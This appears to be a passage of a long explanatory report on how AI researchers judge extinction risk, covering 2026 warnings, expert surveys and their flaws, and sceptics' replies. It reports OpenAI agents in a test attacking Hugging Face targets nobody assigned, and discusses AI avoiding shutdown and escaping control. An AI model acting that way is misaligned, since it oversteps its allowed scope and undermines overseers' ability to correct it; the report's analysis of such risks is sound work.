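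The mild wording also helped. The blogger, who supports the statement, thinks its drafters were right to avoid the word "stop", which would have put off many signers, and to leave the full extent of the danger vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad of the statement but wanted more candour. The signers began by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and experts who see a chance above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately.

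### Individual warnings in September 2026

Pachocki went further than the July statement in a post on 6 September. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), he wrote that people were finding AI harder to understand and control, and that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human help. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences, and he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily.

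Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He gave no probability, and "could" is consistent with a chance as low as 1%.

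Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed in July, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is a stronger claim than the conference authors' median of 10%, because their estimates had no deadline and could include disempowerment. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" solve it.

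Hubinger's job is to work on the problem, and he says his company, which presents itself as unusually careful, hasn't found a remedy. Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that at worst they might hack into something and damage infrastructure. They fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote a paper on that subject with others the same month.

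Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. By 10 September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce it. A warning from someone who used to be less worried is better evidence of a change than one from someone who has always been worried. Hinton, who said that month that 10% was "not unreasonable", had been raising the alarm since at least 2023.

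On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI's abilities. His first reason was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would meet the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, though it would fall far short of extinction. By September 2027, people will know whether such an attack has happened, but if none has, they may still not know whether one was possible.

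Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

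He also thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for alignment research, but the 2023 signers also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, and governments could have started that work however capable the models were.

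Altman agreed with Amodei and promised the same access for evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but doubted that research itself would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would do less about the danger Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

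In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it.

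### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse a particular text, but not how likely they think a disaster is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both reasonably want reducing the risk to be a global priority.

The 70 signers who left public comments on *Pacing the Frontier* held very different views. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to try to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a carefully planned one to one improvised in a crisis. An anonymous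 signer from Meta thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of the leading models.

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of a profession agrees, because nobody counts those who declined. Organisers would publish a list of 1,200 names whether they had shown the letter to 1,200 people who all signed or to 12,000 people, nine in ten of whom refused.

Andrew Trask estimated the share of employees who signed the July statement by dividing the number of signers by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The share was 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google DeepMind and about 4% for the three together. These are minimum figures for support, because Trask counted on the first evening, when some employees may not have heard of the statement and others may have agreed but worried about their jobs. They are also a poor measure of support among researchers, since recruiters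 and sales staff signed too. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, according to thezvi.

A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know that people at those rivals feel the same way, and signatures can show this where an anonymous survey can't. A few hundred well-placed signers may be enough. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the various laboratories, and in China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing.

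### The charge of marketing

In May 2023, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. A company that warns its technology might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that the technology will be extraordinarily powerful. If governments respond with expensive rules, large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

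The timing of Amodei's September essay gave critics more grounds for criticism. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed in June to sell shares to the public, and that investors expected Anthropic's sale that autumn. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read the essay, though Alberto takes Amodei at his word. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a slowdown that binds everyone could also benefit a company already near the front.

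"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote. He said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. He had little financial reason to promote Anthropic. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. This is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives, whose private remarks nobody else can check. Hubinger did confirm in public that he shares the fear, but he still works for Anthropic.

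Marketing also can't explain all of the concern. Bengio and Russell are academics, and the conference authors' 5% median predates ChatGPT. Commercial motives more plausibly explain when companies publicise a warning and which remedies they favour. Even then, a company can profit from a true warning. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could test Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, for example, by looking for such a plan.

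## Whether AI researchers agree about the danger

In September 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was answering the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* cited polls of AI researchers. Etzioni had his own poll, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long and significant work in the field. They were asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years,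 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that rule 92.5% of the fellows saw no foreseeable threat. He could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", although he was publicly warning about AI at the time.

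Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's poll of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But mass unemployment might count as bad on balance, so this poll didn't show that most experts feared extinction either. Etzioni's results did not conflict with these. FHI, the Oxford institute where Dafoe was a research associate, said that in a fuller comparison Etzioni's results were similar to those of a 2014 poll by Bostrom and a colleague. Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data.

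In 2016, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away, or after 2041, as unforeseeable. That cutoff is now 15 years away. Conference authors surveyed in December 2024 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, although that is a lower bar than superintelligence.

### What researchers worry about most

Only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in a survey by a team at University College London, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

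The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) gave answers categorized as existential risk.

The figure is low partly because the team divided the answers so finely. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, though AI Impacts' questions about extinction and disempowerment would cover most of what these people feared. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, since some answers may appear in more than one. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the team's sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because of this division, though she still thinks such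 fears are a small part of the picture. However, no worry was common. Almost nine in ten researchers didn't name malicious use, but that doesn't mean they think it is harmless.

The same people can truthfully give very different answers to "what worries you most?" and "how likely is extinction?" Suppose that 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5%, and that each has a brother who is losing translation work to AI. If a survey asks what worries them most, all 100 will say jobs, even though their median answer would be 5% if it asked how likely extinction is. The open question records only each person's top worry, which depends on how soon and how certain a harm is as well as how bad, while the probability question has them rate a single danger chosen for them.

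O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection to asking for probabilities is that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They also cite sociological work predicting that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. But uncertainty and division are hidden mainly when someone reports only the median. Among the 1,321 conference authors who answered AI Impacts' broad question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. An open question also hides disagreement, because it can't distinguish researchers who dismiss extinction from those who rank it second.

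### Four things experts might agree on

"Experts agree about AI risk" could mean that experts think the risk isn't negligible, that it is large, that it is near, or that it deserves priority. Different groups accept different claims from this list.

The best candidate for a consensus among AI researchers is that the risk isn't negligible. About three-quarters of the conference authors who responded in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or more, which supports this view if 1% counts as more than negligible. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of the 111 respondents, mostly academic machine-learning researchers, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

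AI researchers disagree about whether the risk is large. Across the three direct questions in the December 2024 survey, 51% of conference authors gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but they would not have been a majority if about 15 of the 1,489 respondents had given a lower figure. Only 26% put the chance at 25% or more. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. But of the 59 safety leaders who published their answers in February 2026, at least half put the risk at 25% or higher.

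Fewer still think that extinction is near. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance that AI will cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. In his survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. These opinions can become outdated quickly, since the conference authors brought their own forecast forward by 18 years between 2022 and the end of 2024. Individuals such as Coxon and Hubinger believe that AI may well kill everyone within a few years, but no large survey has found that a majority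 agrees.

How much priority researchers give the danger depends on what it is compared with. About 72% of conference authors want more AI safety research than is done now, in AI Impacts' broad sense of the term, and only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But the University College London answers suggest that few researchers would put extinction ahead of AI's other dangers.

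### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked having to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, because not every researcher believes this will happen.

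That assumption can't account for the headline figure, because it applied to the question about long-run effects and not to the direct questions. Those mentioned only "future AI advances" and got higher average answers. Grace adds that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Asking about extinction may itself make it seem more plausible, and this is harder to rule out because nobody can ask how likely something is without mentioning it.

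Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Yet respondents gave higher estimates when a question named a cause, human inability to control AI, so the vaguer question seems, if anything, to have lowered their estimates.

Dietterich's refusal is also an example of non-response bias, because he stayed out for reasons connected with his views. Grace accepts that this happens but thinks it is rare. In the fourth round, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research, such as drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations can't establish much. About 15% of people who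 saw the 2023 questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Grace's strongest reply is still that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also questioned the sample because AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She suspects, too, that people who get less e-mail, who are often more junior, are more likely to reply.

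The University College London survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. The team gives its response rate as 7.6%, while Grace gives it as 4%. Both figures are defensible. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%), after the team removed those who hadn't ticked the consent box. The survey offered no payment, while AI Impacts paid about $50 and got a 15% response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

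Framing effects could be much larger than any of this. In a side experiment to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, researchers showed some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than other people's. An effect of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

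Grace doubts that the conference authors meant anything so small. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and believes the risk is tiny would type 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would type 5. If 5% really means almost nothing, it is also unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. And if thinking about other rare events led people to correct their answers downward, those who had thought longest about the subject should give the lowest figures, but they give similar or slightly higher ones. As far as she knows, researchers have observed this downward correction only once. Even so, nobody has repeated the experiment with AI researchers. Until someone does, the survey figures are better evidence of which dangers people take seriously than of how probable they think those dangers are.

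It is also unclear whether AI researchers can forecast at all. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that no forecasts of AGI have been resolved, so nobody's accuracy can be checked. It also found that a change of wording can shift estimates of AGI's arrival by 10 to 15 years, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

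Grace agrees that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She says the survey is useful anyway because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The survey disproves that claim even if none of the respondents are good at forecasting.

### Why some researchers see no danger

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei is "deluded". 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that at an event in Seoul the same month, LeCun called the idea of AI taking over the world science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over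 people. He thinks today's systems don't understand the physical world well enough, and that outside mathematics and software they mostly reproduce what people already know.

That exception matters because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Someone who fears that AI will soon speed up its own improvement could accept LeCun's description of current systems but would disagree with him about whether skill in those two areas is enough to produce the other abilities.

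LeCun also holds that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. If so, an intelligent machine would not want power. AI safety researchers respond that an AI could resist its owners without wanting to rule them. They point to instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help it achieve that goal.

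Both sides cite the July attack on Hugging Face as support for their view. LeCun blames the people who ran OpenAI's agents in a badly isolated environment, and says the agents did what their designers built them to do (El Destape's *Está delirando*). Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. Both could be right, since a properly sealed test would have contained even agents that would try to break out. LeCun's explanation is more reassuring to people who expect companies to seal their tests reliably.

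Other sceptics reject only part of the case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that people needn't worry about extinction by 2030, but that AI is already causing harm and many of its risks are real. He believes the constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN in a story carried by Scripps News that "scientific claims require falsifiability", which she thinks predictions of extinction lack. She also doubts specific scenarios. Nuclear facilities, for example, are not connected to the public internet, and the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme had to be carried in on a USB drive. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared building a deadly virus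 to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He added that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but such weapons are rare because laws and controls on supplies work.

Nate Soares replied that these obstacles are beside his point. He worries less about an AI that takes existing nuclear weapons than about one that could start from almost nothing and make its own, or something more advanced. Xing called such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". Soares is right that you can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves she will play, but you would expect it because of her record, which a superintelligence doesn't have.

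Khlaaf's objection has some force against the probabilities themselves, because ten safe years would hardly test them. Suppose you think Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% within a decade, and LeCun's zero are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive after ten years, you should still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance of being right (0.45 ÷ 0.95), since he also thought survival was likely, at 90%. LeCun's zero could also be wrong for decades before anyone found out. People can test the steps in each argument, though, such as whether AI systems avoid being switched off when they have the chance.

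### Whether better arguments would settle it

Sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments, and Field's survey gives this some support. Only 21% of his respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

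Field found two clusters of opinion among respondents. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees it as an agent that may escape control. He attributes some scepticism to unfamiliarity with the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The respondents also can't all have fit neatly into one group. Since 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that people overstate those risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

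Field also tried to change people's minds. He had each respondent read one of four passages, including Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and then asked the same questions again. Their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people reached this stage. The passages were also brief, and longer reading might have had more effect.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, forecast and argue with one another for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20%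 and 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates said the arguments weren't the reason.

These sceptics must have known the case for concern after 80 hours of work on it, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the results noticed that the sceptics left out a point the worried group had used to sum up its own position, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%.

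The two groups differed mainly over what would happen next, and how fast. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Their estimates nearly converged when the institute had them consider the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The median probability was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Many sceptics regarded even their own figures for extinction as worryingly high.

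The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face may be the kind they had in mind, though it did not persuade LeCun, himself a sceptic.

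Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see the disagreement itself as a bad sign. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award warn about superintelligence while the third dismisses the danger. They argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree like that about how a machine works. An immature field usually can't build something so dangerous. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, couldn't have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies grow their systems by training them, they argue, and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work.

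Disagreement among AI researchers about the danger shouldn't reassure anyone. If engineers can't agree on whether a machine will explode, standing next to it is unwise. But researchers in an immature field who don't understand their systems may overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis and tell readers to judge the arguments directly.

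### How much a thousand answers are worth

A poll of a thousand experts provides a thousand pieces of evidence only if each expert investigated the danger separately. Otherwise, they may share the same error, and polling more of them will not correct it. If a thousand people read a thermometer that is two degrees off, their average reading will also be two degrees off.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that *n* people each make an estimate, that their errors are of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

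*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. If *r* is zero, a thousand answers count as a thousand. If *r* is just 0.1, they count as about ten (1,000 ÷ 100.9), and adding a million more people would still leave the total at about ten. Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI researchers, but they read many of the same papers and headlines, so it is unlikely to be zero.

The November 2026 study of language models, whose answers clustered around 10%, is an extreme case. The conference authors' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, five times the models' 4.6. The explanations in 18% of the models' answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and the study's author, Julian Kauk, concludes that the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgement. Making the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Counting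 the 241 models as additional experts would largely mean counting the human experts twice.

The survey respondents' estimates vary widely, so they didn't all copy one number, but a shared bias can still push varied estimates in the same direction. AI Impacts linked to its earlier surveys in its invitations, so some respondents may have known what their colleagues had said. There is similar reason to doubt that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reached their views independently, since most were superforecasters and may have shared habits of thought.

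Where AI researchers got their opinions matters when someone uses those opinions as evidence about the danger, but not when you only want to know what the researchers think. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Hinton has said that his own independent assessment of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, yet he has also called 10% "not unreasonable". If he lowers his figure out of respect for colleagues who disagree, that may be wise, but a poll that includes both his lowered figure and theirs counts their opinions twice.

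Future polls may be even less independent. Language models drafted most of the RAND report on AGI forecasts, while Sarma and colleagues directed and checked the work. A researcher who asks a chatbot about the risk of extinction before filling in the next questionnaire will probably be told it is about 10%.

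## The case that a problem experts discuss is being handled

Many AI researchers have clearly thought about the possibility of a catastrophe, even if their forecasts are unreliable. People sometimes infer in passing that this makes the world safe, though hardly anyone argues for it at length. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), accept that AI could accidentally kill millions of people, and think flawed systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. They then reassure the reader that mitigating such flaws is "already the focus of a great deal of AI research".

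That describes effort, not results. In the same sentence they hope the work will get more of the attention it deserves, so they don't seem to think it gets enough. Later they defend spending relatively little on asteroid strikes, a danger scientists know well but society can tolerate because a strike is unlikely.

### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest version of the reassuring position is that experts have analysed the problem, so an outsider need not start from scratch. This is largely right. Researchers have argued for years about whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI, for example, and anyone who wonders about this would be unwise to ignore what they wrote.

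But the experts disagree. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the sceptical side, because most critics make their case in newspapers, blogs and interviews. An outsider can learn the main arguments from the experts, but can't assume that scholars have tested both sides equally.

The strong version is that experts are managing the problem. To get there from the modest version, you have to explain how knowing about a danger leads people to control it, and optimists have at least five explanations.

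### Prizes for solving known problems

Scientists want credit, and they get it by solving problems that their colleagues recognise as important. A famous unsolved problem should therefore attract talented people without anyone organising them. If AI safety is such a problem, the more researchers talk about it, the more of them will try to solve it.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) worked out how this might happen. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, which is the more promising method, or guess and build models. If every chemist studies the photographs, nobody builds models, and they never find the structure if only model-building would have worked.

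In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. Each chemist's chance of winning is the chance that her method succeeds, divided by the number of chemists using it. When the X-ray laboratories get crowded, a chemist there has better odds with model-building, so she switches.

Kitcher wrote a method's chance of success with *n* workers as

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the highest chance the method could ever reach, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose that there are 100 chemists, that *k* is 0.1, and that *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models. Like Kitcher, assume that the two methods can't both succeed. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance of finding the structure is 50%. The prize-seekers settle at 63 on X-rays and 37 on models, where nobody gains by switching, and the chance rises to 79%. A planner with complete control over the chemists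 could add less than half a percentage point.

So selfish ambition can serve a scientific community well, and so can stubbornness. Kitcher mentions Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved it impossible.

Kitcher's argument is hard to apply to AI because his chemists have already decided to work on the molecule. He leaves open how many scientists go into each field, and notes that the difficulty of retraining may keep them from moving. AI researchers can also win fame and a good deal of money by making systems more capable. The chemists can tell whether an answer is right, but someone who claims to have made superhuman AI safe may have no safe way to check. Even the ideal division of labour leaves about a one-in-five chance that nobody finds the molecule's structure.

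Kitcher also considered methods that produce little until enough people work on them. A large community can then get stuck on the popular method, because a researcher who leaves it alone achieves too little to have a real chance at the prize. He thought laboratory heads who could move whole teams might solve this. AI researchers seem prone to getting stuck in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimistic about controlling AI, write that the field has tended to herd around popular ideas and sidelined neural networks for decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, quotes the passage in a reply to them. *The division of cognitive labor* (2018) cites critics who object that models like Kitcher's ignore how science funding works. A researcher who wants to switch to AI safety still needs funding.

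### Warnings that defeat themselves

The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict disasters often forget that others will try to prevent them, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution. Schubert also mentions forecasts of environmental disaster and the year-2000 computer bug. He thinks most or all of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe, but that people worked hard to avoid it.

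Schubert gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions, which describe what will happen all things considered, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. An alarming prediction can turn out false because it frightens people into preventing the predicted outcome. On this view, the prominent discussion of AI risk is a reason to expect the risk to fall.

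Suppose a dam has a 40% chance of bursting if its owners leave it alone and a 5% chance if they repair it, and there is an 80% chance they will repair it. The overall risk is 12% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%). A forecaster with sleepwalk bias would say 40%. But suppose the owners hear the 12% figure, relax, and become only 30% likely to make the repair. Their reaction raises the risk to about 30% and makes the accurate forecast wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same problem, in which a low estimate makes the disaster more likely. Schubert also warned that "if pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions".

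How far this should lower estimates of AI risk depends on what people were asked. The Delphi study asked its experts to assume business as usual, so its figures are warnings about that scenario. AI Impacts didn't tell respondents to ignore prevention in its direct questions. A respondent who answered carefully has already allowed for prevention, so lowering her figure because people will react counts their reaction twice. Many respondents probably were less careful, and Schubert may be right about them.

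He doesn't claim that people always wake up in time. He thinks they are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if:

- it arrives too fast for them to react;
- they can't easily see whether it is coming;
- they can see it, but more immediate concerns seem more pressing;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
- the technical problem is harder than they first thought.

Schubert himself suggests that AGI may be a danger that is hard to see coming. If Hubinger and Amodei are right about how fast AI could improve and how hard it is to control, most of the other conditions apply too.

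Readers of Schubert's essay replied with examples of disasters that people had time to stop. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew didn't fill the lifeboats. Another reader pointed out that swapping examples can't show whether people usually overestimate disasters. That would require a representative sample of past warnings, with a record of what happened after each.

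Even then, a warning that didn't come true is hard to interpret. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, and that this hasn't happened. People may have guarded against it, or it may never have been much of a threat. Only the first explanation supports Schubert. Meanwhile, the psychological harm chatbots have caused some people surprised most observers.

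### Safety as part of the product

Car engineers plan for brakes themselves rather than leaving them to a separate profession, because they know that a car without working brakes is unfinished. If AI is like other products, the people who build it will make it safe for the same reasons that they make it work.

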